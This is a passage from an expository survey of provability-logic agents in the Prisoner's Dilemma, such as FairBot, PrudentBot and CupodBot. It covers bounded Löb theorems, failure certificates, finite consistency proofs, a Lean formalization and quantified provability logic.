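A G-fair agent must cooperate when it has such a proof, but it doesn't have to defect otherwise, so CooperateBot is trivially G-fair. To be unexploitable as well, an agent must cooperate only when it has a proof, as FairBot does. The journal version of the work, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019), puts more emphasis on this combination. Its abstract describes agents that sometimes reach mutual cooperation and never cooperate with a defector.

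PrudentBot is not G-fair, because it can find a proof that its opponent cooperates and still defect. Its second test often requires a proof that some search fails, and that proof may exceed the length limit. Critch's result therefore doesn't establish the 2014 claim that all the theorems have bounded versions.

### Two questions about the threshold

In step 3 of the proof, the system itself has to prove that k outgrows log k + j + e(j), because the next steps happen inside the system. For FairBot this is easy, since PA proves that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k. But the general theorem has f(k) in place of k, and the system may be unable to prove that f(k) grows fast enough even when it does.

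For example, let f(k) be k, unless the system has a proof of a contradiction with at most 2ᵏ symbols, in which case let f(k) be 0. If the system is consistent, f(k) is always k, so it grows as fast as anyone could want. Now let P be the sentence "this system is consistent". The system can prove, for all large k, that if P has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P is true:

- If f(k) is 0, there is no such proof.
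- If f(k) is k, a proof of P with k symbols would lead, by Gödel's second theorem, to a proof of a contradiction. That proof would be longer than k but much shorter than 2ᵏ, so f(k) would have been 0.

The function f must *provably* grow fast enough. If it only had to grow fast enough in fact, the theorem would imply that the system proves its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

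Levine seems to have this in mind when listing "internal domination" as a requirement of Critch's theorem. Levine also mentions a "repaired cooperation argument" for bounded FairBot, but doesn't explain what was wrong with the original.

Stevens (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Version of Löb's Theorem*, raises a different worry, that the threshold k̂ might be too large for any program with an ordinary budget to reach. The axioms of PA are true of the ordinary numbers, but also of "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number. Stevens argues that k̂ might be one of these extra elements, because an agent that reasons in PA can't tell which structure it is in.

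This objection doesn't work. FairBotₖ is a program that checks finite strings, and whether a string is a valid proof doesn't depend on which structure anyone has in mind. The theorem is a statement about ordinary numbers, made from outside the system. Even if one proved it in PA, it would still be true of the ordinary numbers, so some ordinary k̂ would have the required property. But Stevens is right that the theorem may be less useful than it looks, because k̂ could be an ordinary number and still be far too large for any computer.

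### A concrete proof system

Critch's theorem applies to any proof system that meets its assumptions. Duclaux and colleagues chose a specific system, PA with two extra constants for the actions "cooperate" and "defect", and proved the properties they needed. An extra axiom states that one constant is 0 and the other is 1, without specifying which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof therefore gives another proof of the same length. They use this symmetry to settle the match between bounded FairBot and CupodBot.

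The length of a proof also needs an exact definition. Proofs here are trees, and each node contains a finite set of formulas. The length of a proof is the total number of symbols at its nodes, plus one for each node, plus the number of symbols in any term used as an example to prove a "there exists" statement. By this measure, a proof is always at least as long as the sentence it proves, and only finitely many proofs have length at most k. The bounded box □ₖ is therefore an arithmetical formula about a finite search.

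With these definitions, the first of the four assumptions holds because the system contains PA, and the second because it writes numbers in binary. The third is unnecessary because the proof never uses abbreviations. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker version of the fourth, with a polynomial bound of degree 16 on internal proof checking instead of a linear one. If a sentence has a proof of length ℓ, then the statement that it has one has a proof whose length grows no faster than ℓ¹⁶.

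This is still good enough for the theorem, because the argument above applies e only to the small budget j, which is a power of log k. Raising j to the 16th power gives a higher power of log k, which k eventually exceeds. Bounded FairBot's cooperation with itself therefore no longer depends on an unproved assumption about efficiency, at least in this system.

### What the machine checked

Duclaux and colleagues did all this in Lean 4, the proof-checking software that Saitou and Noguchi used for Solovay's theorem. The code has about 159,000 lines and some 11,000 theorems and lemmas. AI agents wrote most of it in about two months, while the researchers designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure.

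The first 23,000 lines define the system, the programs and the length of proofs, and prove the bounded Löb theorem assuming a limit on how long the system takes to check its own proofs. The next 96,000 lines, about 60 per cent of the whole development, prove that this limit holds, which is one line in Critch's list of assumptions. Logicians usually pass over this step quickly, because it is clear that a system like PA can check its own proofs. It takes far more work to show how long the checking takes for every rule, in a way that the system itself can verify.

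Since Lean checks every step, it doesn't matter who or what wrote the proofs. The development adds no axioms to Lean's three standard ones and leaves no gaps in the proofs. But Lean can't check whether a definition means what its name suggests. If the definition of proof length left out some of the symbols, for example, Lean would still accept the theorems, but they would no longer be about budgets in the intended sense. A reader therefore has to trust Lean, the library of mathematical logic that the work builds on, and ten definitions. These fix the language and axioms, the length of a proof, the bounded box, the way sentences refer to programs and formulas, and what it means for a program to take an action. Duclaux and colleagues restate them in a single file so that people can read them without reading the rest.

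Duclaux and colleagues got these results by proving what FairBotₖ would do, not by running it. Its search is finite, but there are far too many strings to check.

### How large is large enough?

None of this gives a value for k̂. Duclaux and colleagues distinguish two kinds of result. Some hold at every budget, such as FairBotₖ's defection against DefectBot, because the system never proves anything false, so the search must fail. Others, including even FairBotₖ's cooperation with CooperateBot, hold only "for all sufficiently large k". Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem, which states that any sentence true in every structure satisfying the axioms has a proof, to show that the necessary proof exists, but the theorem doesn't give its length.

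Rough arithmetic indicates what the argument can guarantee for two copies of FairBot. Step 3 requires e(j) to be smaller than k. Here j is again taken to be (log₂ k)², ignoring all constants. If the work of checking a proof grew linearly with its length, as Critch assumed, the condition would be (log₂ k)² < k, which is true for every k above 16. With the 16th power, it becomes (log₂ k)³² < k, which, apart from some trivially small values, is true only when k is above 2²⁵⁶, a 78-digit number. A smaller j helps, but even if j were just log₂ k, the budget would have to be about 10³² symbols. The real constants would push these figures higher.

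The copies might start to cooperate at a far smaller budget. The 16th power is only an upper limit on the work needed for checking, and there may be a shorter proof of cooperation that doesn't follow Critch's argument. But at present the theorem doesn't guarantee cooperation at any budget that a computer could use.

Levine poses to mathematicians the open problem of finding an explicit threshold for k above which two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate, given a specific system and a specific way of coding proofs. Levine suggests starting with two given agents and a system weak enough for a computer to carry out the search, and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then repeat this for a family of agents and see whether the threshold grows polynomially with the length of the agents' descriptions.

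The more general problem concerns Löb's theorem itself. If □P → P has a proof of k symbols, where □ has its usual, unbounded meaning, Levine asks for the least upper bound on the length of the shortest proof of P, as a function of k and the length of P. The step that adds the most length to Löb's proof is proving that the auxiliary sentence is provable, and Duclaux and colleagues have shown that the length of this step is at most polynomial in their system. The whole proof should therefore have a polynomial bound too, but that bound would still lack explicit constants, and nothing suggests that the 16th power is the best possible. Levine writes that explicit constants would take the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", meaning that it would give a specific number of symbols that is enough to prove P.

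## What changes when an agent must prove that a search failed?

Two copies of FairBotₖ cooperate because both of their searches succeed. In many other matches, an agent acts as it does because its search finds nothing, and its opponent has to prove that the search fails. For example, FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBotₖ only if it can prove that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, so it needs a proof that another proof doesn't exist. We call such a proof a failure certificate.

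Every failed search with a budget of k symbols has a certificate, because only finitely many strings have at most k symbols and a proof in PA can check them one by one. But the length of a certificate that checks every string grows exponentially with k, and an agent with a budget of k can only use certificates of at most k symbols. The agent therefore needs a much shorter argument that the search fails.

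### A search whose failure is too expensive to prove

Duclaux and colleagues show that such an argument can't always fit within the search's own limit on proof length. Their example is a self-defeating program, AntiBotₖ, which plays against a copy of itself. It looks for a proof of at most k symbols that AntiBotₖ defects against AntiBotₖ. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

1. Suppose that the search succeeds. Then AntiBotₖ cooperates. But PA proves only truths, so AntiBotₖ also defects, which is impossible. The search therefore fails.
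2. Because the search fails, AntiBotₖ defects. The sentence it was trying to prove is true.
3. Now suppose that one could prove, in at most k symbols, that the search fails and AntiBotₖ therefore defects. This is exactly the proof that AntiBotₖ was looking for, so the search would have succeeded. No such proof exists.

If A is the sentence "AntiBotₖ defects against AntiBotₖ", the program's code gives A ↔ ¬□ₖA, which means that A is true exactly when it has no proof of at most k symbols. This is Gödel's sentence with a length limit. Unlike Gödel's original, A has a proof in PA, but all its proofs are longer than k symbols.

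For arbitrary sentences, certificates are probably far longer than k. Deciding whether a sentence has a proof of at most k symbols is NP-complete, which means that a "yes" is easy to check given the proof, and that every other question with easily checked "yes" answers reduces to this one. If every failed search had a certificate of length polynomial in k, a "no" would be easy to check too, and the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

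To certify that FairBotₖ's search for a proof of "DefectBot cooperates" fails, PrudentBot usually needs to show only that PA has no short proof of a contradiction. PA has a short proof that DefectBot defects. Adding it to a k-symbol proof that DefectBot cooperates would give a contradiction in only slightly more than k symbols.

### Finite consistency statements

Let Con(n) be the finite consistency statement "no contradiction has a proof of at most n symbols". By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove that Con(n) holds for every n, but it proves each particular case, since each case is a finite check. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) credits Harvey Friedman with the question of how long these proofs must be. In 1979 Friedman proved that they need at least n^ε symbols, for some fixed ε greater than 0, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák later proved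 that a polynomial number is enough for a large class of theories that includes PA.

The lower bound comes from a sentence A like AntiBot's. If A has a proof of at most k symbols, PA can check that proof and can then prove □ₖA and hence ¬A. In the system of Duclaux and colleagues, this check takes at most about k¹⁶ symbols, so A and ¬A yield a contradiction of about that length. So Con(k¹⁶) implies A, and PA has a very short proof of this implication. If Con(k¹⁶) had a proof much shorter than k, then A would have a proof of at most k symbols, which it doesn't. A proof of Con(n) therefore needs at least about n^(1/16) symbols, ignoring constants. Checking proofs in fewer symbols would raise this bound.

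Con(n) takes only about log n symbols to write down. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) points out that the n^ε bound is therefore exponential in the length of the sentence, and that Gödel's second theorem follows from it. If PA had one general proof of Con(n) for all n, filling in a particular n would give a proof of about log n symbols, which is less than n^ε for large n.

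The upper bound adapts the obvious argument for consistency: the axioms are true, the rules of proof preserve truth, and a contradiction is not true. This argument can't be formalized in PA for all proofs, because no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical formulas. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of limited complexity, and truth for those can be defined in PA. Pudlák estimated the length of the definition and of the proofs that it has the required properties, and found that the total is polynomial in n.

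PrudentBot needs a more exact answer than either bound provides. Duclaux and colleagues ask whether Con(n) has a proof of about n symbols. They call this the bounded consistency problem, and to their knowledge it is open. More precisely, they ask whether Con(k − a log k) has a proof of at most k + b log² k symbols, where a and b are constants.

Tighter bounds are known for theories that have finitely many axioms and can code finite sequences, provided the proof system has a convenient rule for naming objects. In such a theory, the length of the shortest proof of Con(n) is between a constant multiple of n/log² n and a constant multiple of n. These bounds wouldn't settle the problem even if PA had finitely many axioms, because a linear upper bound allows the shortest proof to have 100n symbols, which is far over budget.

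### PrudentBot on a budget

In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell asked whether a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. Duclaux and colleagues construct one. PrudentBotₖ cooperates when it finds two proofs, each at most k symbols long, showing that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. It always halts, and it is unexploitable for the same reason FairBot is.

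Nobody knows whether PrudentBotₖ cooperates with FairBotₖ, because the answer depends on the unsolved bounded consistency problem. PrudentBotₖ's second test requires a certificate that FairBotₖ's search against DefectBot fails. If the certificate fits within k symbols, only the first test remains, and both agents cooperate by the bounded version of Löb's theorem. If it doesn't fit, both agents defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove both conditionals for all large k. They also prove that a certificate that fits would yield a proof of Con(n) of about n symbols. Whether PrudentBotₖ cooperates with itself is unknown for the same reason, since each copy must prove that the other's search against DefectBot fails.

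Duclaux and colleagues work out PrudentBotₖ's matches against fourteen programs, including itself. Six of the outcomes depend on certificates. If the certificates fit, PrudentBotₖ cooperates with four of the fourteen: itself, FairBotₖ, a program that simulates its opponent, and CIMCIC, a conditional cooperator described below. If they don't fit, it defects against all fourteen, just as DefectBot would, even though it was designed to be more discriminating than FairBot. Its defection would be harder to prove than DefectBot's, though, so CupodBot would cooperate with it.

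This uncertainty does not appear in provability logic. An unbounded PrudentBot defects against itself and against FairBot if it runs both tests in PA, where no certificate exists, and cooperates with both if it runs the second test in PA+1. With a budget, the certificate exists even in PA, so the outcome is no longer settled by Gödel's second theorem and depends on the certificate's exact length.

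According to Duclaux and colleagues, the remedy from the unbounded case is unavailable here because an agent with a budget cannot move to a stronger system, only to a larger budget. This is true of their framework, in which every program searches for proofs in the same system. If PrudentBot keeps a budget of k for its first test but may use some fixed power of k for its second, then by Pudlák's upper bound it can certify that FairBotₖ's search fails. When two such PrudentBots meet, each must also prove within k symbols that the other's second test succeeds. It only has to prove that a certificate exists, and because the certificates are built the same way for every k, a short general argument should be enough.

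The number of symbols in a proof depends on whether it can reuse lines. Pudlák lets a proof reuse an earlier line any number of times. Proofs in the system of Duclaux and colleagues are trees, so a line used twice must appear twice, along with everything above it. Pudlák warns that converting a proof to this form can make it exponentially longer, so the upper bound may not hold for tree proofs, though the lower bound still does.

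It also seems possible to keep the stronger system, since a program can search for PA+1 proofs of at most k symbols. PA+1 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves Con(n) by substituting a value for n, which takes about log n symbols. Pudlák notes that the same is true of any theory that proves another consistent. A PrudentBot that ran its second test in PA+1 should therefore find its certificates against FairBotₖ easily. This supports Barasz and colleagues' claim that their theorems hold for bounded agents "with the right parameters", provided the choice of theory counts as one of those parameters.

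When an agent's opponent uses a stronger theory, a larger budget is probably a poor substitute for strengthening the agent's own theory. If a version of FairBot searches in PA+1, the certificate has to rule out short contradictions in PA+1. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) restates a conjecture of Pudlák's which implies that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of these statements. If the conjecture is true, a PrudentBot confined to PA would need a budget that grew faster than any power of its opponent's.

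Proving conjectures of this kind will be hard. Pudlák observes that even a weaker one, that every theory has some other theory whose finite consistency it can't prove in polynomial length, implies P ≠ NP. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) describes what the conjectures would mean for a sceptic who accepts only some weak system of reasoning and wants to know whether it is worth looking for a contradiction in PA. If they are true, any proof we could show her would rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof, so she could read a million pages and still not know whether PA had a contradiction a million pages long.

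### Exchanging the two actions

*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* ends with ten open problems, three of which are to find the outcome of a particular match. In the first, FairBotₖ plays CupodBotₖ, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects. Critch, Dennis and Russell conjectured that FairBotₖ defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates. They saw an argument from symmetry that supports this but isn't conclusive. By that argument, the programs should take opposite actions because each is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" exchanged, and FairBotₖ can't be the one that cooperates because it is unexploitable. The symmetry is imperfect because the two actions aren't exchanged inside the proof checker that both programs use. If "defect" were slightly easier to reason about than "cooperate", one search could succeed where its mirror image failed.

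Duclaux and colleagues removed this obstacle by making the two action constants interchangeable in their proof system. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Exchanging the two constants throughout a proof gives an equally long proof of the exchanged sentence, because the only axiom that mentions them comes in both orders.
2. Exchange the actions throughout a program, including inside the sentences it tries to prove. This turns FairBotₖ into CupodBotₖ and vice versa.
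3. By step 1, a program's search succeeds exactly when the exchanged program's search does. So if two programs play *a* and *b* against each other, the exchanged programs play the opposites of *a* and *b*.
4. Exchanging both programs in this match merely swaps the players' seats. CupodBotₖ must therefore do the opposite of whatever FairBotₖ does.
5. FairBotₖ is unexploitable, so it defects and CupodBotₖ cooperates.

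Step 3 is harder than it looks because sentences refer to programs by code number, and exchanging two constants doesn't change a number. A sentence about FairBotₖ would still be about FairBotₖ after the exchange. Duclaux and colleagues therefore give each program and its mirror image a shared number, and add the two constants in an order that shows which of the two the name refers to. Exchanging the constants then changes one program's name into the other's.

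The result holds at every budget, and nobody has to find a failure certificate, because the symmetry links the outcomes of the two searches. But it depends on a system built to be exactly symmetric. In another system, the two searches might differ by a few symbols, and the argument would have to account for the difference.

For unbounded agents, GL gives a miniature version of the same proof. Let a mean that FairBot cooperates and d that CupodBot defects. Then

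a ↔ □¬d and d ↔ □¬a.

Swapping the letters leaves this pair of equations unchanged, and the solution is unique, so a ↔ d. The agents therefore take opposite actions. FairBot cannot be exploited, so it must be the one that defects, which agrees with the earlier calculation on the chain of heights.

### Conditional agents

The other two matches involve agents that try to prove an "if" statement about themselves. DIMCID, short for "defect if my cooperation implies your defection", looks for a proof that if it cooperates, its opponent defects. It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. This seems a sensible precaution against exploitation. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* poses DIMCID's match with CooperateBot as an exercise marked "easy" and gives mutual cooperation as the answer.

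That answer is wrong for large budgets. Let p mean that DIMCID defects and q that its opponent does. The statement "if I cooperate, you defect" is ¬p → q, which is equivalent to p ∨ q. For an unbounded DIMCID,

p ↔ □(p ∨ q).

If PA proves p, it also proves p ∨ q, so DIMCID defects and p is true. Thus PA proves □p → p, and by Löb's theorem it proves p. The argument assumes nothing about q, so DIMCID defects against every opponent. Duclaux and colleagues prove the bounded version the same way: for each opponent, DIMCID defects at every large enough budget.

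This is the five-and-ten problem again. DIMCID proves "if I cooperate, CooperateBot defects", which is true only because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. The mistake was easy to make because the sentence seems to be about CooperateBot. The same reasoning answers the second of the three questions, what happens when FairBotₖ plays DIMCID. DIMCID defects, so FairBotₖ finds no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

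The third match is between CupodBot and CIMCIC, which cooperates if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. CIMCIC can't be exploited, because if it cooperates, the implication it proved is true and its opponent cooperates too. Critch, Dennis and Russell proved that CIMCIC cooperates with itself and with FairBotₖ when the budget is large. They could rule out only one outcome of its match with CupodBot. CupodBot never exploits anyone, so it can't defect while CIMCIC cooperates.

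Duclaux and colleagues show that each of the remaining outcomes corresponds to a different answer about which proofs fit within k symbols:

- If CIMCIC can prove that its cooperation implies CupodBot's, both cooperate.
- If it can't, but CupodBot can prove that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither proof fits, CupodBot cooperates and CIMCIC defects.

Either proof would yield a proof of Con(n) of about n symbols. A negative answer to the bounded consistency problem would therefore settle the match in CIMCIC's favour. GL gives the same outcome for the unbounded agents. If m means that CIMCIC cooperates and c that CupodBot does, then m ↔ □(m → c) and c ↔ ¬□¬m. At height 0, CIMCIC cooperates and CupodBot defects. At every height from 1 up, both boxes are false, so CIMCIC defects and CupodBot cooperates.

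Other matches have the same gap. Duclaux and colleagues consider all 78 pairings of twelve programs, including each program with itself, and settle 69. The remaining nine all involve FairBotₖ or CIMCIC, which cooperate only when they have a proof. The simplest is FairBotₖ against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent's code is identical to CupodBotₖ's. Against FairBotₖ this search always fails, so CupodTrollBot cooperates. A person can see this at a glance, but FairBotₖ has to prove that the search fails. If that proof is too long, FairBotₖ defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

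One of the ten problems requires an agent that would need such certificates by design. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma has a third action, "encroach", which is more tempting and more harmful than defecting. CDEBot should cooperate if it can prove that both players cooperate. Otherwise, it should defect if it can prove that both defect, and encroach if it can prove neither. Critch, Dennis and Russell want CDEBot to reach mutual defection with an opponent that encroaches unless it proves that CDEBot defects. The opponent would have to prove that CDEBot's search for a proof of mutual cooperation fails, because CDEBot defects only if that search fails. In the unbounded version, with the opponent searching in PA, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out and both agents encroach. With budgets, the outcome again depends on whether a certificate fits within the budget.

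### Weaker theories instead of shorter proofs

A budget limits the length of an agent's proofs, but one can also limit what the agent assumes. Samuel Buss's theories of bounded arithmetic do this in a way that corresponds to feasible computation. In PA, one can prove that every number has a property by showing that 0 has it and that if n has it, so does n + 1. In S¹₂, the basic theory in Buss's family, the second step is instead to show that if half of x, rounded down, has the property, so does x. Reaching x from 0 then takes only as many steps as x has binary digits. S¹₂ also restricts which properties this rule applies to, and it has no exponential function.

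Pudlák describes the main link to computation, Buss's witnessing theorem. If S¹₂ proves that for every x there is a y with some NP property, then a polynomial-time algorithm finds such a y for each x. A proof of such a statement in PA does not guarantee an efficient algorithm.

Although S¹₂ is weak, it can reason about proofs. It satisfies the three Löb conditions, so Löb's theorem and every other theorem of GL hold for it. These theorems are enough to calculate the outcomes of matches between unbounded modal agents. If all the agents searched for proofs in S¹₂ instead of PA, every match would have the same outcome, including FairBot's cooperation with itself.

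Solovay's completeness theorem, that GL contains every general principle about provability in PA, may not carry over to bounded arithmetic. In 1993 Alessandro Berarducci and Rineke Verbrugge studied a close relative of S¹₂ and showed that its provability logic includes GL, but left open whether it includes further principles. Solovay's proof relies on PA proving that if a number with some checkable property exists, then its existence is provable. If bounded arithmetic could prove this in the same generality, NP would equal coNP.

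In bounded arithmetic, it is also harder to find a stronger theory that proves the weaker one consistent. The full theory S₂ allows Buss's form of induction for many more properties than S¹₂ does. Yet Pudlák used estimates of finite consistency proofs to show that S₂ can't prove S¹₂ consistent, even if one considers only proofs made up entirely of bounded formulas. An agent that must prove that a search in S¹₂ failed would therefore gain little from the extra induction. It would need something closer to an explicit consistency axiom, like the one PrudentBot gets from PA+1.

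GL itself still doesn't track proof lengths. Critch, Dennis and Russell ask for a version in which every box carries a proof length, and for a program that uses it to calculate the length limit each agent needs. Bounded versions of the Löb conditions already track the lengths of proofs that exist. To cover failed searches, the logic would also need a rule for how long a proof of ¬□ₖ⊥ must be, and an exact rule would require solving the bounded consistency problem.

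## What does the decidable language leave out?

GL leaves out more than proof length. Even with unlimited proofs, a modal agent can't react to the way its opponent's program is written, consider every possible opponent at once, or weigh probabilities. Some of these gaps are necessary for every match to be computable, while others exist only because modal agents were given a simple definition.

### Only behaviour counts

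Call two agents Y and Z behaviourally equivalent if, for every opponent, PA proves that they take the same action against it. The proof by Barasz and colleagues that a modal agent X treats such agents alike has three steps:

1. Against Y, X's action is φ([Y(X)], [Y(W₁)], …), where W₁ and so on are the simpler agents that X's rule mentions. Against Z it is φ([Z(X)], [Z(W₁)], …).
2. Y and Z are behaviourally equivalent, so PA proves [Y(X)] ↔ [Z(X)], and likewise for each of the simpler agents.
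3. Replacing a sentence by a provable equivalent never changes the value of a GL formula, even inside a box. So PA proves that X does the same against Y as against Z.

A behavioural agent responds in the same way to any two opponents that behave identically. CliqueBot is not behavioural, because it defects against a reworded version of its own program even if that version acts exactly as CliqueBot does. This is why CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

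The language could let agents compare their texts and still be decidable. In any particular match, "my opponent's text is identical to mine" is either true or false, so one could replace it with ⊤ or ⊥ and compute the outcome as before. The designers left text out because they wanted cooperation that doesn't depend on wording.

The restriction does affect what a safety theorem is worth. JustBot cooperates when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot:

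[JustBot(X)] ↔ □[X(FairBot)].

The right-hand side is also FairBot's rule, so the two agents take the same action against every opponent. If a modal agent defects against JustBot, it must therefore defect against FairBot too. PA proves only true statements, so it cannot prove that the agent cooperates with FairBot. JustBot then defects as well, so no modal agent can exploit it.

An ordinary program can easily exploit JustBot. The program compares its opponent's text with FairBot's, cooperates if they match and defects otherwise. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it and scores 0 points while the program scores 3. FairBot scores 2 against the same program. Both bots cooperate with the program, so their scores differ only because it treats them differently. FairBot's safety proof assumes nothing about the opponent, whereas JustBot's works only if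 the opponent is a modal agent.

### Why there is no best modal agent

No program X can get the best possible score against every opponent, because someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. A modal agent can't single out X by its text, but it can still punish X for its behavior. For example, TrollBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 2 points against TrollBot, while FairBot and PrudentBot get only 1 each because they sensibly defect against DefectBot.

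The evil decision problems target one decision theory, but one can build a troll to target any difference in behaviour between modal agents. Suppose that modal agent X cooperates with some modal agent W, while modal agent Y defects against W. Some PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. An agent that cooperates when PA+n proves that its opponent cooperates with W will then cooperate with X and defect against Y. An agent that tests for defection against W instead will cooperate with Y and defect against X. So whenever two modal agents behave differently, each does better than the other against some third agent.

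Barasz and colleagues don't expect to see a TrollBot "arising naturally", and they think PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents it would meet, but they don't have a formal version of that judgement.

A second obstacle is that some opponents are too slow to predict. Write □ⁿ⊥ for ⊥ with n boxes in front, which is true at the heights below n and false from n up. For each n there is an agent

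[WaitFairBotₙ(X)] ↔ ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → [X(WaitFairBotₙ)]).

The first part makes it defect at heights 0 to n, whoever the opponent is. Above that, it cooperates if its opponent has cooperated at every lower height from n up. Barasz and colleagues state that any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBotₙ once n is large enough. They only sketch a proof, but there is a short one on the chain of heights:

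1. Suppose that X defects against DefectBot at every height from m up, and that n is at least m.
2. X's action at height n depends only on lower heights, where WaitFairBotₙ defects against everyone, just as DefectBot does. So X defects at height n.
3. From height n+1 up, WaitFairBotₙ cooperates only if X cooperated at height n. So it defects at every height.

X does not always end up defecting too, although the published sketch aims to show that it does. One counterexample is an agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot, but it eventually cooperates with every WaitFairBotₙ and gets 0 points.

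A stronger theory only postpones the problem. A FairBot that searches in PA+(n+1) achieves mutual cooperation with WaitFairBotₙ but not with WaitFairBotₙ₊₁. CooperateBot gets 2 points against every WaitFairBot.

In matching pennies, a game of pure conflict, one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* shows that for any finite set of modal agents in one seat, some modal agent in the other seat beats them all. At each height up to some limit, the winning agent makes the move that would have beaten its opponent's move at the height below, then repeats its last move from there on. Every modal agent eventually settles on one move, so an agent with a high enough limit is still responding when its opponents settle, and it wins. Choosing a modal agent at random doesn't prevent this, because some finite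 set of agents always has nearly all the probability. The modal version of the game therefore has no equilibrium.

Barasz and colleagues compare their obstacles to earlier results about Turing machines that read each other's code. Luca Anderlini proved in 1990 that no machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, found that rational play is possible on many domains of games and opposing algorithms, but that no single algorithm is rational on all of them. The modal results follow the same pattern even though an algorithm can compute every match between modal agents, so undecidability can't be the whole explanation. A modal agent has a fixed formula that reaches only a limited distance up the chain, and someone can always design an opponent around it.

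### "For every opponent"

An agent's decision to cooperate might reasonably depend on how its opponent treats others. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent that cooperates with Y only if some formal system proves that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable. "Unexploitable" is a claim about every opponent Y could have. GL can express such a claim for a finite list of opponents by joining one statement about each with "and", but it cannot express "for every Z".

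In a version simple enough to work out by hand, the agent searches for both proofs in PA+1 and counts Y as unexploitable if no program that always halts can exploit Y. PA would be too weak, because it can't prove that even FairBot is unexploitable. Such a proof would imply that FairBot defects against DefectBot, which is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent. PA+1 can prove FairBot unexploitable because, as in the case of successors, PA's proofs about what a halting program does can be relied on in PA+1.

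FairBot therefore passes the second test, and by the usual Löbian argument, the two agents cooperate. JustBot fails the test because an ordinary program exploits it and PA+1 proves only true statements. The agent applying these tests treats FairBot and JustBot differently even though they are behaviourally equivalent, so no modal agent can imitate it.

Individual matches like these can still have proofs, but no general algorithm remains. Quantified provability logic adds variables, predicates and "for every x" (∀x) to the language of GL. A realisation replaces each predicate with an arithmetical formula that has the same number of variables, and the logic consists of the formulas for which PA proves every realisation. Vardanyan's theorem states that this set is Π⁰₂-complete. A Π⁰₂ question has the form "for every m, is there an n that passes some mechanical check?" "Complete" means that membership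 in the logic is a question of this kind and that every other such question reduces to it.

So no algorithm can decide which formulas belong to the logic, or even list them, which means that no computable set of axioms generates exactly these formulas. De Almeida Borges and Joosten (2021), in *An Escape from Vardanyan's Theorem*, note that Vardanyan's theorem still holds if formulas may use only a single one-place predicate and may not put one box inside another. They also point out that ordinary provability logic looks just as complex by definition, since a formula belongs to it only if every realisation of the formula has a proof. Solovay's theorem showed that this logic is GL, which is decidable, but no similar simplification exists once one adds quantifiers.

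Even the order of "provable" and "for every" matters. *Strictly Positive Fragments of the Provability Logic of Heyting Arithmetic* (2023) gives the standard examples. The principle □∀x A(x) → ∀x □A(x) always holds, but its converse, the Barcan formula, doesn't. The converse fails for FairBot with a proof budget. For each budget k, PA proves that FairBotₖ defects against DefectBot, because the search is finite. But PA can't prove the single statement that this happens for every k, because that would again prove PA consistent.

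Quantifiers also break the fixed-point theorem, which is what turned a match between modal agents into something one can solve. Iwata and Kurahashi (2019), in *Fixed-point properties for predicate modal logics*, describe a counterexample by Craig Smoryński, in the natural quantified version of GL:

p ↔ ∀u □(p → P(u)).

One can read this as an agent that cooperates if, for every u, it proves that its cooperation guarantees P(u). In one chain of heights, the objects at height n are the numbers from n up, and P(u) holds at height n unless u is n+1. At height 0 every box is true, so p is true. At height 1, the number 1 is a counterexample, because at height 0 p is true and P(1) is false, so p is false. At height 2 the number 1 is no longer among the objects, and p is true again. p keeps alternating forever as the height increases. Any sentence built from P alone eventually stops changing on this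 chain, so none can be the solution.

The diagonal lemma still guarantees that the agent exists as a sentence of arithmetic, but no formula in the modal language gives its action. Iwata and Kurahashi prove that solutions exist if one limits the number of heights in advance, and they give an algorithm for finding them. The formula the algorithm produces depends on the limit.

### Richer languages that stay decidable

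Decidability doesn't require ruling out all quantifiers. De Almeida Borges and Joosten mention that Sergei Artemov and Giorgi Japaridze proved the one-variable part of quantified provability logic decidable. For a fixed Y, "every Z that Y cooperates with cooperates back" needs only one variable, so this part covers general principles about tests for unexploitability. It doesn't determine whether a particular Y passes, because that depends on Y's code. An agent that checked whether Y cooperates only with unexploitable agents would need a second variable, which could make the logic undecidable. *Recursive inseparability of classical theories of a binary predicate and non-classical logics* (2025) proves that for versions of quantified GL limited to finite structures, two variables and a single one-place predicate are enough for undecidability.

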